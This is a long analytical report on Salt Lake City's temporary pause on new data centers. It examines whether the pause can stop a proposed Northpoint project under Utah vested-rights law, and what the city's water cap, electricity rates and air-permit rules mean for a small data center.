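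The council can still make up for some of this by holding a hearing while the pause is in force, which Section 10-20-504 does not prohibit. It must also adopt the permanent rules through the ordinary procedure, which requires the planning commission to hold a public hearing first.

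## Whether the pause can stop the Northpoint project

On the night of the vote, the city council warned that the pause might not stop the Northpoint project that prompted it. According to the summary of Stevens's report, which cites the council, the project could still move forward under current zoning because of "an existing agreement."

Qlevr may not need an agreement, because Utah law also protects anyone who filed a complete application before the rules changed. Either protection could be enough on its own. The agreement is hard to assess because little is known about it, but the protection for applicants has a clear legal test. The result depends mainly on whether the June building permit application was complete by November 17. If it was, the pause probably can't stop the project.

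### The existing agreement

The summary doesn't give the agreement's parties, date or terms. Davila and Semerad don't mention an agreement, although Semerad's article appeared two days after the vote.

The council was probably referring to a development agreement, which must include the city as a party under the Utah Code. A lease or purchase contract between Qlevr and the landowner would not qualify and could not bind the city. The council may also have been speaking loosely and meant only that the developer had applied in time.

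If there is a development agreement, the private party is most likely the developer of the Scannell Logistics Campus. The name of the lot's recorded owner includes the address 2691 North 2200 West, which JLL also gives as the address of the campus. This makes it more likely that the lot is part of the campus, but it doesn't show that Scannell has an agreement with the city.

The early history of the campus suggests that it didn't need a development agreement. Salt Lake City Council's *2200 West Construction and Resources*, an archived 2023 page for residents, explains that the land's zoning already allowed warehouses of the size planned. The developer therefore never presented the project to the planning commission or the council. Cities usually obtain development agreements when an owner wants something from them, such as a rezone, and the page doesn't mention an agreement.

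The second phase did need the city's cooperation. It included the new road along 2900 West, whose permit was on hold until the city annexed unincorporated land. Council staff planned to brief the council to find a solution. The parties evidently found one, since the city annexed land in the area in June 2025 and JLL's site plan gives October 2026 as the road's completion date. The solution may have involved a contract, because Scannell was also rebuilding 2200 West with a sidewalk, a bike lane, new utilities and a landscaped berm, and cities often put such promises in writing.

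The Northpoint plan is a less likely source of a development agreement. Tarbet reports that the council expected such agreements from owners who sought a rezone before the new zoning district existed, but Qlevr's site already had BP zoning and needed no rezone. A Scannell agreement is plausible, especially one about roads or annexation, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

### What an agreement can fix

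Section 10-20-508 of the Utah Code governs development agreements. A city may include any term it considers necessary or appropriate for the purposes of the land use act, but the agreement can't limit the city's authority to enact future land use regulations or require it to rezone land later. If a term differs from the zoning already in force, the council has to approve the agreement by the procedure for a zoning change, including a planning commission recommendation and a public hearing. Ordinary land use law governs anything the agreement doesn't address.

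An agreement that dealt only with 2900 West would therefore not help a data center. A promise never to remove data centers from the BP district would not help either, because the council can't sign away its power to change the zoning.

The difficult case is a clause that lets the owner build under the BP rules in force when the parties signed. Developers of large sites often want such a clause because they build over many years and need to know what they will be allowed to build. The council could still change the rules for everyone else, but an opponent could argue that a city unable to apply a new law to a 434-acre campus has given up some of its authority over that land. The clause would be easier to defend if the council had approved it after a public hearing.

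Utah development agreements also commonly let a city apply a new rule to the land if a compelling, countervailing public interest requires it. If this agreement has such a clause, Salt Lake City could try to invoke it by citing the harms it listed in the pause.

If the agreement preserves the BP rules for the whole campus, not just Qlevr's lot, another data center developer could apply to build on the undeveloped part during the pause. The council would then have paused new data centers everywhere else in the city while leaving them possible on a large site beside the homes it wanted to protect.

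### Which day's rules apply

A Utah landowner has no right to keep favorable zoning indefinitely. The council can remove a use from a district, and an owner who hasn't applied to build has to accept the change. Filing a complete application gives the owner much more protection.

Under Section 10-20-902, an applicant who has filed a complete land use application and paid the application fees is entitled to have the city review it under the rules in effect on that date. The city must approve the application if it meets those rules. This is the applicant's vested right, and the law makes two exceptions to it:

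- **Compelling, countervailing public interest.** The authority deciding the application formally finds, on the record, that approval would jeopardize such an interest, and specifies the interest in writing.
- **Pending ordinance rule.** Before the applicant filed, the city had formally begun to change its rules in a way that would prohibit the project.

A vested right preserves all the rules that applied when the application was complete, including restrictions on the developer. If Qlevr's application was complete in June, the project could be built as a permitted use in the BP district, but it would be subject to the daily water limit the council adopted in March. The noise, heat and energy standards that city staff are now drafting would not apply to it.

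The applicant must also act on an approval with reasonable diligence to keep it valid, so a developer can't get one and hold it for years while the rules change.

### Western Land Equities v. City of Logan

The vested rights rule comes from a 1980 Utah Supreme Court decision, *Western Land Equities v. City of Logan*. The developer owned about 18 acres in a manufacturing district where Logan's zoning also allowed single-family homes, and it proposed a subdivision of moderately priced houses. Officials did not want homes there, and during the dispute the city changed its zoning to prohibit them. The court ruled for the developer.

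In most states at the time, a developer gained protection from rule changes only after obtaining a permit and spending substantial money in reliance on it. The Utah court thought this rule encouraged waste and uncertainty. Developers had to start spending before they knew whether the law would protect them, and courts then had to decide how much spending was enough, which is much harder than establishing an application date. The court also thought it unfair for a city to change its rules after an owner had followed them.

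But the court did not want a filed application to override every public interest, so it created the two exceptions now in the statute. It recognized that an application could draw attention to a serious problem for the first time, and that a city might then have good reason to change its zoning and apply the change to that application.

This gives Salt Lake City its best argument, because the council changed the rules soon after it learned of the project. But city staff had held the application since June, and the council had dealt with data centers in Northpoint in August, during the 9.64-acre rezone. So the city knew data centers might come to Northpoint, even if the council didn't know about this one.

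The court's response to Logan's objections is even less helpful to the city. Logan argued that limited road access would make fire protection difficult. The court answered that the problem would be no less serious with a factory on the land, which the zoning plainly allowed. A judge could apply the same reasoning to Northpoint, where the pause still lets a developer build a warehouse. The city would need evidence that a data center was significantly worse than a warehouse, and the most obvious source is the data center's emergency generators.

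### Whether the building permit application counts

The statute protects a "land use application", but the June filing was for a building permit. That may not count as a land use application, because a building permit review also covers matters unrelated to zoning, such as structural safety.

The Utah Code defines a land use application as one that a city requires and that a land use applicant submits to obtain a land use decision. A land use decision is an administrative decision about a land use permit or application. These definitions are partly circular and don't mention building permits. But when a use is permitted outright and needs no hearing, the city normally checks whether the project meets its zoning at the building permit stage. *Western Land Equities* also applied its rule to building permits, so the June application probably counts as a land use application.

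The June application may also be open to challenge because an architect submitted it, not the recorded owner. A land use applicant must be the property owner or the owner's designee, and the code defines the owner as the holder of legal title. The application meets this requirement if the owner authorized the architect. If nobody had the owner's permission, the city could argue that there was never a valid land use application. A developer planning to spend $105 million probably got permission, but the city should check.

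Qlevr's September application to the Utah Division of Air Quality doesn't give Qlevr a vested right against the city, because that application is a state requirement. For the same reason, the division's request for more information doesn't show that Qlevr's application to the city was incomplete.

The council had much more discretion in August because the definition of a land use application excludes applications to amend a land use regulation. The developer of the 9.64 acres therefore gained no vested right by requesting a rezone.

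### Whether an exception applies

The city probably can't use the pending ordinance rule against an application that was complete in June 2026. The council formally began to rewrite Northpoint's zoning in November 2023, but the result was the M-1A district, which allowed data centers with closed-loop cooling. A pending change also stops affecting new applications if the city doesn't enact it within 180 days, and more than two and a half years had passed by then.

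Tarbet reports that in February 2023 council members discussed making it a priority to remove the BP zone. If they had removed it and rezoned the Northpoint land before June 2026, the developer could not have relied on the BP rules. Discussing the change was not enough to prevent that, because the rule requires the city to formally begin the process.

The public interest exception is more promising because the council has already made written findings of harm. The city could argue that these findings also cover Qlevr's application. It could also argue that Section 10-20-504, the source of the pause, lets a council prohibit the construction of any building and doesn't distinguish projects that already have an application on file.

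Section 10-20-902 requires the land use authority to make a finding about the particular application. The Utah Code lets a council name itself as the land use authority, but a city ordinarily leaves building permits to staff. If Salt Lake City has left them to staff, staff would have to make a separate finding. The pause refers only to "a proposed data center", which suggests that the council had Qlevr's project in mind but doesn't explain why approving this design would jeopardize a public interest.

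The city's broader reading would also make vested rights very weak. Any council that disliked an application could pass a temporary ordinance the next day, recite a public interest and stop the project. *Western Land Equities* was meant to prevent cities from changing the rules in this way. A court would probably want evidence about the project itself. Salt Lake City could still make a written finding based on such evidence, but it would need to obtain it first.

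### How the dates work out

On November 11, The Salt Lake Tribune reported that city officials still had to approve the building permit. The city is therefore unlikely to have issued the permit in the six days before the vote. The table compares that case with the three others, first under the ordinary rules and then assuming that an agreement preserves the BP rules for the land.

| Situation | Ordinary rules | With an agreement that preserves the BP rules |
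|---|---|---|
| The city issued the permit before November 17 | The project can go ahead if the developer proceeds with reasonable diligence | Same result |
| The application was complete before November 17, but the city had not issued a permit | The old rules apply unless the city can use an exception | The old rules apply for a second reason |
| The application was still incomplete on November 17 | The pause applies | The project may still go ahead |
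| A new applicant files in December | The pause applies | The project may go ahead if the agreement covers its site |

The most important question is whether an application is complete. An application is complete when it meets the form requirements in the city's ordinances and the applicant has paid all applicable fees. Reviewers often request corrections to plans for a large commercial building, and a request to move a wall or clarify a drawing doesn't necessarily mean that the application was incomplete. A missing document is more serious if the city's rules require it at filing.

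Fees could also cause a dispute. Cities commonly charge for plan review when the applicant files and collect the permit fee when they issue the permit. The statute refers to application fees, so an applicant who had paid for plan review could reasonably claim that its application was complete even if it still owed the permit fee.

The right vests when the application becomes complete, which may be later than the filing date. If the developer filed in June and supplied the last required document in October, the October rules would apply, and they still allowed data centers in the BP district. If the last document arrived on November 20 instead, the pause would apply.

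Qlevr therefore has good reason to keep its June application active. If it withdrew the application and filed a new one in December, it would be in the same position as any other new applicant. A major redesign could have a similar effect if the city treated it as a new application. The International Building Code, the model code that Utah uses, also treats a permit application as abandoned after 180 days unless the applicant has pursued it in good faith or received a permit. For a June application, that period ends between November 28 and December 27. The city can grant extensions, and a developer who was answering reviewers' questions would probably be safe.

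Even a project with a vested right has to pass the remaining checks. City staff can reject plans that violate the BP district's setback or height standards, or building and fire codes. Qlevr still needs the state air permit to run its generators. But the city can't refuse the building just because it has since decided that data centers don't belong there.

The city's permit records should settle most of this, since they would show when the application was filed, which documents it included, when the applicant paid and whether the owner gave permission. The full text of the pause would show whether the council tried to cover applications already on file. The agreement is also essential. If it names the land and fixes the allowed uses, the dates in the permit file may hardly matter.

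### Legal challenges elsewhere

Developers have fought data center pauses with lawsuits and threats of large claims. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a developer sued over a pause, claiming a vested right to build and saying it had spent more than $11 million. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its pause after two weeks, facing a $100 million claim.

The Chatham County case raises the same basic question as Northpoint, but the developer's spending matters more there. North Carolina's law on moratoriums protects, among others, developers who have spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on an earlier valid approval. Utah's rule, in Section 10-20-902, depends on the application, so a developer can have a vested right after spending little beyond the cost of the plans and fees, but has none after spending $11 million on land and engineering without filing an application. Qlevr would therefore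 have to prove only that its application was complete in time, not how much it has spent in Northpoint.

Hill County is a weaker comparison because Texas counties have no general zoning power, so a developer there could challenge the county's authority to impose a pause. Utah law expressly gives cities that authority. The Texas case is more useful as a warning that a local government may abandon a pause if the possible financial cost is far more than it can risk, whether or not a court would have upheld it. Qlevr's lawsuit in Inver Grove Heights had a similar effect.

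In Utah, a developer who sues over vested rights would usually ask the court to order the city to process the application under the old rules. Before going to court, either side could request an advisory opinion from the Office of the Property Rights Ombudsman, a state office that helps resolve disputes between landowners and governments. The opinion isn't binding, but a party that ignores it and then loses in court on the same issue may have to pay some of the other side's legal fees. Requesting an opinion would be a fairly cheap way for Salt Lake City to test its position before the dispute became as expensive as the one in Minnesota.

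The landowner could also claim that the pause is a taking, meaning a restriction so severe that the government must pay compensation. This claim looks weak and is less of a threat to the city than the vested rights claim. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that building bans lasting 32 months in total were not automatically a taking. Salt Lake City's pause lasts less than a fifth as long and still allows the owner to build a warehouse.

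### Petro's "soft power"

If Qlevr has a vested right, the council's main option may be the "soft power" that Petro mentioned to KSL. The city would have little to bargain with, because it couldn't threaten to deny a permit that the law entitles the developer to receive.

The city might do better to seek changes to the project, such as the sound wall and closed-loop cooling that Qlevr offered in Minnesota. The landowner may also be open to persuasion, especially if it is connected to Scannell and needs the city's cooperation on the rest of the campus. Residents would benefit more from a binding promise of quieter generators than they would if the city fought a long lawsuit and lost.

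The city would need to put any promise from Qlevr in writing, which it could do through a new development agreement. Section 10-20-508 requires a city to tell an applicant in writing which of the applicant's established legal rights an agreement would restrict, and the city can't enforce a restriction on a right it failed to disclose. To get an enforceable promise, Salt Lake City might therefore have to acknowledge that Qlevr was free to build without making one.

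## Water and electricity

The council wants the pause partly for two citywide reasons, to protect water and to keep residents' electricity bills from rising. Very large data centers can strain water supplies and raise bills, but a building the size of Qlevr's other projects would probably have little effect on either. Since 2021, Salt Lake City has limited how much water a new data center may use, and a 5 MW center would probably stay well below the limit even if it evaporated water to keep cool. Electricity rates depend on costs across much of Utah, so a pause in one city can do little to hold them down.

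### The 200,000-gallon cap

Data centers were part of the reason Salt Lake City considered a cap on water use. In November 2021, city planner Daniel Echeverria told the council that businesses with potentially heavy water use, such as bottling plants and data centers, had asked about moving to the city, according to the public radio station KUER (2021). The proposed limit was 300,000 gallons a day. Councilman Dan Dugan thought this was too high and suggested 200,000 or less. On December 7, the council adopted a cap of 200,000 gallons a day for new commercial and industrial uses.

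The first version of the water use cap left out some areas, including the city's northwest quadrant. In late 2022 the council extended the cap to parts of that quadrant and to neighboring communities that buy the city's water. KSL's *Salt Lake City expands industrial, commercial water use cap through new ordinance* listed large data centers among the projects the change would affect. Laura Briefer, the city's public utilities director, said the cap still gave businesses "a lot of flexibility", because many plants of the kinds it covered already used less water than it allowed.

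The emergency ordinance of March 2026 addressed a gap in these rules. The cap applied only to commercial and industrial uses, and government facilities were exempt. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had bought an 833,000-square-foot warehouse west of the airport and planned to turn it into a detention center for about 7,500 people. Mayor Mendenhall estimated that the center would use 1 million to 2 million gallons of water a day, five to ten times the cap. The council extended the cap to all new nonresidential uses and kept the government exemption only for facilities that mainly provide social services.

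The March ordinance changed little for data centers. News From The States reported that the city already prohibited new commercial and industrial projects that would use more than 200,000 gallons of water a day.

The water shortage was another motive for the city. Less than a week before proposing the ordinance, Mendenhall had moved the city to the second stage of its water shortage plan, which asks homes and businesses to save water voluntarily. The city and others sued over the detention center, and the project fell through during the summer. The council still adopted a permanent cap unanimously on September 15, five days before the temporary version would have expired. Farms, schools, places of worship and hospitals are exempt, along with the social service facilities.

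Some council members wanted a lower limit. Briefer had told them in July that most industries, including food processing, could operate within 200,000 gallons, with oil refining a rare exception. If so, the cap stops only extreme users. Petro said she "would be happier if we went even stricter", according to KSL's *Salt Lake City wants to limit nonresidential water use*. At the August hearing, one resident suggested 100,000 to 150,000 gallons.

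The council kept the higher figure but asked for a report within nine months on whether to reduce it, according to the Salt Lake City Council's *Maximum Daily Water Use Text Amendment* (2026). The report is therefore due around mid-June 2027, a month after the pause ends. Unless staff finish it early, the council will have to set its water rules for data centers without the report.

### What the cap counts

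The ordinance that the administration sent to the council limits a land use to an annual average of 200,000 gallons of potable water a day. The cap applies to the combined water from every meter that serves the land use, so a developer can't avoid it by adding meters. A business that starts below the cap can't expand past it later.

Data centers need the most cooling in summer. Because the limit is an annual average, a building could use far more than 200,000 gallons on a hot July day and make up for it in winter. The city's supply is also under the most pressure in summer, when people water their lawns. The limit covers only potable water, so a data center would not have to count untreated water it used for cooling.

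Applicants must certify their expected water use to the satisfaction of the public utilities department, so city staff should be able to get an estimate from Qlevr even though the company hasn't given one to the public.

The cap appears in both the zoning code and the utilities code. Kimmel (2026), in *Maximum Daily Water Use Text Amendment*, a council staff report, explains that having it in the zoning code lets planners reject a project whose expected water use is above the limit. If the cap were only in the utilities code, the city might have to approve the building and then take action against the owner for exceeding it, after the owner had already spent millions of dollars on a cooling system.

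### Evaporative and closed-loop cooling

A data center's water use depends mainly on how it gets rid of heat. With evaporative cooling, water absorbs heat from the building and then passes through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. The operator has to replace the water that evaporates, and also has to regularly drain and replace some of the remaining water because minerals build up in it.

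A closed-loop system circulates the same liquid through sealed pipes. The liquid picks up heat from the servers and releases it to the outside air through large radiators, often with the help of chillers, which work like refrigerators. After the first fill, the system needs very little water.

Closed-loop cooling saves water but usually takes more electricity. Evaporation removes heat with little electricity, especially in Utah's dry air. Without it, fans and chillers use more power, most of all on hot afternoons, when air conditioners already put a heavy load on the grid. The closed-loop requirement in Northpoint's M-1A district therefore helps with the council's concern about water but somewhat worsens its concern about electricity. Generating the extra electricity also offsets some of the water savings, because many power plants evaporate water for cooling.

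The term "closed-loop" can also be misleading. A data center may cool its servers with a sealed loop but cool that loop with an evaporative tower outside, which could use a great deal of water. Its developer could still truthfully call the server cooling closed-loop. Qlevr's Minnesota plan doesn't seem to work this way, since the company expected to add very little water after filling the system.

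### How much water a 5 MW data center could use

The Northpoint project's size and cooling method are unknown, but the likely range of its water use can be estimated. One scenario assumes that the building has the 5 MW capacity of Qlevr's other projects but uses evaporative cooling, and that it needs 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The 1.8-liter figure was not measured at any Utah data center, and the true figure would vary with the weather and the equipment.

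At full power, a 5 MW data center uses 5,000 kilowatts × 24 hours = 120,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. At 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, it uses 216,000 liters of water a day, or about 57,000 gallons, which is less than 30% of the cap.

The cap of 200,000 gallons is about 757,000 liters, enough for roughly 420,000 kilowatt-hours a day at 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour. A data center would reach the cap if it ran at about 17.5 MW around the clock. The table shows how the results change with other assumptions. It includes a 370 MW data center because that is the average size of the seven now under construction in Utah.

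| | 1 liter per kWh | 1.8 liters per kWh | 3 liters per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 MW data center | 19,000 gallons a day | 34,000 | 57,000 |
| 5 MW data center | 32,000 gallons a day | 57,000 | 95,000 |
| 370 MW data center | 2.3 million gallons a day | 4.2 million | 7.0 million |
| Size at which the cap is reached | 31.5 MW | 17.5 MW | 10.5 MW |

A 5 MW data center uses less than half the cap in every column. Even the lowest limit suggested at the August hearing, 100,000 gallons, would not block it. To force a building like this to use closed-loop cooling, the city would have to set a much lower cap or require the cooling method directly, as it did in M-1A.

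The cap already rules out the largest projects if they use ordinary evaporative cooling and city drinking water. At 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, a 370 MW data center would use 21 times the limit. In 2022 KSL repeated an estimate from Venkatesh Uddameri, then a professor at Texas Tech University, that data centers typically use as much as 3 million to 5 million gallons of water a day. At the same rate per kilowatt-hour, a data center would have to be roughly 260 to 440 MW to use that much, so the estimate is little help in estimating a small one's water use.

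The cap does less to limit water use by many medium-sized data centers, because it applies to each one separately. Ten centers just under the limit could together use almost 2 million gallons a day, as much as the high estimate for the detention center. This possibility is the best water argument for the pause, because Northpoint still had open business park land, where the closed-loop rule may not have applied, and the city had no limit on combined use. But the argument concerns future applications and doesn't show that the one proposed data center would endanger the city's supply.

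### The drought and the Great Salt Lake

The council voted near the end of a very dry year. Utah's snowpack, which provides 95% of the state's water supply, was the lowest on record last winter, and the summer was the hottest since at least 1895. In September, over two-thirds of Salt Lake County was in extreme drought. Almost 60% of the city's drinking water had come from Deer Creek Reservoir, compared with 30% to 40% in most years, according to KSL's *Salt Lake City sets new daily nonresidential water use cap*.

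The drought had begun to ease by the time of the vote. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah sees big improvement with latest drought map* (2026) reported on November 7 that heavy rain had improved conditions in southern, central and eastern Utah. According to Roth's *Utah snowpack off to strong start, but reservoirs lag as state waits* (2026), the mountains had received nearly twice their normal October and November precipitation by early December, but reservoirs still lagged. Most of the winter was still to come, and a wet autumn doesn't guarantee a good snowpack.

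The Great Salt Lake's southern arm stood at 4,190.5 feet above sea level on December 1, according to KSL's *'There is more that we have to do'*. That is 2 feet above the record low of 4,188.5 feet, which The Salt Lake Tribune's *Great Salt Lake not expected to hit new low in 2026* (2026) dates to November 2022, but at least 7.5 feet below what officials and researchers consider the minimum level for the lake.

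Evaporative cooling is a concern for the lake because the water goes into the air, while much of the water people use indoors goes down the drain and can flow on toward the lake after treatment. Still, the data center in the Northpoint example would use a small amount, 57,000 gallons a day, or about 64 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot). By comparison, leasing agreements with farmers and cities dedicated nearly 84,000 acre-feet to the lake in 2026.

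Customers of Salt Lake City's water system used a little more than 20.5 billion gallons in the first ten months of 2026, according to KSL's *Salt Lake City tried to save 10 million gallons of water*. A data center using the full 200,000 gallons a day would have added about 0.3% to that total, and the 5 MW example would have added less than 0.1%.

The concern is reasonable despite these percentages. The city had asked its customers to save 10 million gallons a day, and they came within 5% of that goal during a record-hot summer. One data center using water at the cap would offset 2% of the target, and ten would offset 20%. The city has asked residents to water their lawns less, so it has good reason to ask a new business to use a cooling system that needs almost no water, which it could do without banning data centers.

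### How a data center can raise other people's bills

Salt Lake City gets its electricity from Rocky Mountain Power, the largest electric utility in Utah. The company is a regulated monopoly, so customers generally can't choose another supplier, and the Utah Public Service Commission decides what it may charge. In a general rate case, the company adds up the cost of its power plants, lines, fuel and operations, plus a return for its investors. The commission then decides how much of the total each group of customers, such as households or businesses, should pay, normally based on how much electricity the group uses overall and at the busiest hours.

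A new data center brings in revenue for the utility by buying electricity, but it may also require new power plants, transmission lines or substations. If the new equipment costs more than the data center pays toward it, other customers make up the difference. They may also have to pay if the utility builds for a data center that closes early or uses less power than its owner predicted.

But a new customer can also lower everyone's rates. Take a made-up utility with $100 million in costs that sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, for an average price of 10 cents. A data center then adds 100 million kilowatt-hours of sales:

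- **If serving it costs another $5 million,** the average price falls to about 9.5 cents, because the utility spreads its existing costs over more sales.
- **If serving it costs another $20 million,** the average price rises to about 10.9 cents.

The price stays the same if the added cost is exactly $10 million. So the effect on bills depends on the grid's spare capacity and how the commission divides the costs, not just on the data center's size. A small data center near a substation with spare capacity could easily lower other customers' bills a little, while a huge one that needs its own power plant could raise them a lot unless it pays for the plant.

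In its finding on bills, the council did not indicate which case it meant. Neither Davila nor Semerad reports an estimate of how much a data center in Salt Lake City would add to a household's bill.

### Utah's large-load law

Utah legislators had already tried to protect households from the cost of the biggest data centers. Until 2025, Rocky Mountain Power had no separate process for very large customers and had to include them in its general rate calculations, according to Route Fifty's *Competing Senate bills try to answer the question* (2025). State senator Scott Sandall sponsored S.B. 132 to change this. He argued that data centers' loads were "very hard to service" under the regulated monopoly system (Deseret News, 2025).

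The law took effect on May 7, 2025. A large customer must first ask the utility for service. The utility has up to six months from the start of its evaluation to work out what new equipment the customer would need and what it would cost. They negotiate a contract that must make the customer pay all the added costs of serving it, including long-term maintenance. The customer must also provide financial security to protect others if it fails to pay.

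The Public Service Commission has 60 days to review the contract. Under Utah Code's *Large-Scale Electric Service Requirements* (2025), the commission must approve the contract if the customer, rather than existing ratepayers, bears the added costs and the contract meets the law's other requirements. If the utility and the customer can't agree within 90 days of the evaluation, the customer may buy power from another supplier. The customer can also arrange a private power system that isn't connected to the grid.

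These protections are strong as written, but they depend on correctly identifying which costs a customer has caused. That is simple for a power line that runs to one data center, but much harder for a transmission upgrade that also serves a growing city. The commission has only two months to review how those costs are assigned, and ordinary rate rules don't apply to the contract.

In February 2026 Governor Spencer Cox, legislative leaders and Rocky Mountain Power announced the first major agreement under the law. They said in a press release, published by Utah Business (2026), that the agreement protects existing customers from additional costs. The law requires this protection, but the claim came from the people who made the deal and wrote the law, and only future rate cases can show whether it is true.

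The Northpoint project is almost certainly too small for the law to apply. The law covers new service expected to reach 100 MW within five years, or an increase of the same size by an existing customer. Earlier drafts set the threshold at 50 MW. Qlevr's data center is estimated at 5 MW, a twentieth of the final threshold, and would still be below it at ten times that estimate.

Qlevr or its customer would therefore pay Rocky Mountain Power's ordinary business rates, and any costs those rates didn't cover would go into the general calculation. Those costs would probably be small, since the data centers under construction in Utah will together need about 500 times as much power as a 5 MW building.

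### Why a city pause does little for bills

Rocky Mountain Power's household rates don't depend on which city a data center is in. If the pause led a developer to build in another city the company serves, Salt Lake City's residents would share any extra costs just as they would if the data center were in Northpoint. They would also lose the property tax revenue. The pause could help with bills only if it kept a data center out of the company's territory, or if other local governments adopted similar rules.

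The city also can't decide how the utility divides its costs, because that power belongs to the Public Service Commission. Salt Lake City could most directly protect residents' bills by taking part in rate cases or asking the legislature to lower the 100 MW threshold. The pause gives the city time to write standards on efficiency or backup power, but these would affect bills only slightly.

A medium-sized data center would be more concerning than the one Qlevr has proposed. A 50 MW building with true closed-loop cooling could easily meet the water cap and would be too small for the large-load law to apply. It would pay ordinary rates for ten times as much electricity as a 5 MW center uses. Before the pause, the business park zoning would have allowed it, and neither the council nor that law would have required its owner to show that other customers wouldn't pay for the new lines and power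 plants it needed.

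## Air, noise and light beside homes

The council based the pause partly on a finding that a data center would harm nearby residents through air pollution, construction, noise and light. For a building the size of Qlevr's other projects, noise is probably the most serious problem, and the company hasn't shown how loud the Northpoint data center would be. The data center's diesel generators would add little to the valley's pollution over a year, but they could make the air next door much worse for a few hours if they all ran at once. Light and construction would probably be no worse than from the warehouses the city still allows on the same land.

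### Why a data center on grid power needs an air permit

Because servers fail within moments of losing power, data centers usually have batteries that take over immediately and diesel generators that start soon afterward and run until the grid comes back. Operators also test the generators regularly, often once a month. Federal rules allow them to run for up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance and set no limit for emergencies.

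Diesel exhaust contains fine particles, which get deep into the lungs, and nitrogen oxides. One of these oxides, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the lungs directly. Nitrogen oxides also help form ozone in summer sunlight and more fine particles in winter, and the Salt Lake area has trouble with both. In winter, warm air often traps colder air and pollution in the valley, as Grist's *These data center developers asked Trump for an exemption from pollution rules* explains.

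### How the state decides

A developer whose generators need a permit applies to the Utah Division of Air Quality. The Utah Administrative Code requires the application to include the typical operating schedule, a construction schedule and any final plans. A division engineer then asks for anything missing. Qlevr's application, filed on September 30, was still at this early stage when The Salt Lake Tribune reported on it in November.

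Once the division has the information, it estimates the emissions, reviews the pollution controls and may use a computer model to predict pollution levels around the site. It then announces whether it intends to approve the project and posts the draft permit. *Section R307-401-7* of the Utah Administrative Code gives the public 30 days to comment. During the first 15 days, anyone can ask for up to 30 more days or for a hearing, which must be held in the area of the project. The director considers the comments and can change the permit before making a decision. The city council passed the pause without a hearing, but Northpoint residents could get one from the state, though it would cover only air pollution.

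Some projects avoid this process. The Utah Administrative Code's *Section R307-401-9* exempts sources that emit less than 5 tons a year of each main pollutant, if they meet limits on hazardous pollutants. In November 2025 the Utah Air Quality Board (2025) added a separate exemption for some emergency engines. Dungan Adams, the engineer now handling Qlevr's application, presented the rule and said its thresholds would prevent harm to air quality. Utah Physicians for Healthy Environment objected in *Permit by Rule* (2025) that such exemptions limit residents' say over new pollution in their neighborhoods. If the missing information showed that Qlevr's engines qualified for an exemption, Northpoint residents could lose their chance to comment.

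Federal requirements may also loosen. In July 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to stop requiring public comment on permits for minor sources, which generally have relatively low emissions. Cabrera (2026) reports in *Utah environmentalists worry about proposed EPA rule to skip public comment* that states could still take comments. Utah's own rule would continue to require them unless the state changed it.

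### What the state can refuse

Utah's Division of Air Quality can't reject a data center just because its neighbors don't want it. Under the Utah Administrative Code's *Section R307-401-8*, the director "will issue" an approval if the project meets conditions on pollution controls and air quality rules, and will not if it doesn't. *Section R307-410-1* provides for an emissions review to ensure that a new source won't interfere with federal air standards.

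The division can also set conditions that make a project acceptable instead of refusing it. Trinity Consultants' *UDAQ Expands Modeling Authority with New Emissions Impact Assessment Guidelines* (2024) explains that modeling can lead the state to restrict an engine's hours or require a taller exhaust stack or particular pollution controls. Distance affects the results because exhaust spreads out before it reaches homes farther away.

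The Utah Department of Environmental Quality has no authority over noise, and Utah has no rules on how much heat a data center can release. Tim Davis, the department's head, called these "major gaps" at a meeting in August, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Utah has 'major gaps' in regulating noise, temperature from new data centers* (2026). He also said it was important to put compatible uses next to each other, which is the city's job in Northpoint. At the same meeting, state representative Doug Fiefia asked who would be accountable for problems that no agency covered.

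### Ozone and fine particles

The Salt Lake area doesn't meet the federal ozone standard. EPA's *Finding of Failure To Attain and Reclassification of an Area in Utah* (2024) moved the Northern Wasatch Front, which includes Salt Lake City, from "Moderate" to "Serious" after the area missed a deadline for meeting it. A court later put the change on hold. In April the EPA (2026) proposed to repeal the change, arguing that the area would have met the standard without pollution from abroad. Knox (2026) points out in *Focused on pollution from far away, feds propose raising northern Utah's ozone* that the proposal was not based on cleaner air.

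The classification matters most for large polluters. A source generally counts as major if it could emit 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in a Moderate area, or 50 tons in a Serious one. Major sources face much stricter requirements. Davis told legislators that it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to build a major new gas-burning power source on the Wasatch Front. Qlevr's backup generators would almost certainly be too small to count as a major source.

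The EPA has approved Salt Lake City's return to compliance with the 24-hour fine-particle standard set in 2006. The approval doesn't automatically make reviews easier for new engines. Trinity Consultants' *2026 Annual Compliance Reporting and Hot Topics in Utah* (2026) reports that Utah now requires modeling of daily and annual particle levels for projects above certain thresholds.

### How much the generators might emit

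Qlevr hasn't published the number or type of its engines, so the table gives a rough estimate of their emissions. Producing 5 MW takes about 6,700 horsepower, ignoring generator losses. ALL4, an environmental consultancy, reports that Virginia has allowed emergency generators to emit 6.0 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour. State regulators there have drafted a limit of 0.6 grams for future diesel generators at data centers. The table applies both rates to 5 MW of generators at full power.

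| Hours of running in a year | At 6.0 grams | At 0.6 grams |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (one hour a month) | 0.5 tons | 0.05 tons |
| 50 | 2.2 tons | 0.2 tons |
| 100 | 4.4 tons | 0.4 tons |
| 500 | 22 tons | 2.2 tons |

Tests often run engines below full power, so actual emissions could be lower. Under Utah's 2024 guidance, emergency generators are likely to need modeling if they emit 2 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, down from an informal threshold of 10 tons. But the older type of engine would reach 2 tons after about 45 hours, so even a small data center could need modeling.

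Permits in Northern Virginia give a similar result. Cabrera cites a Sierra Club analysis of about 10,500 data center generators there, which total nearly 27,000 MW. Their permits allow about 13,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and over 650 tons of fine particles a year. Scaled to 5 MW, the limits would be about 2.4 tons of nitrogen oxides and 240 pounds of fine particles a year.

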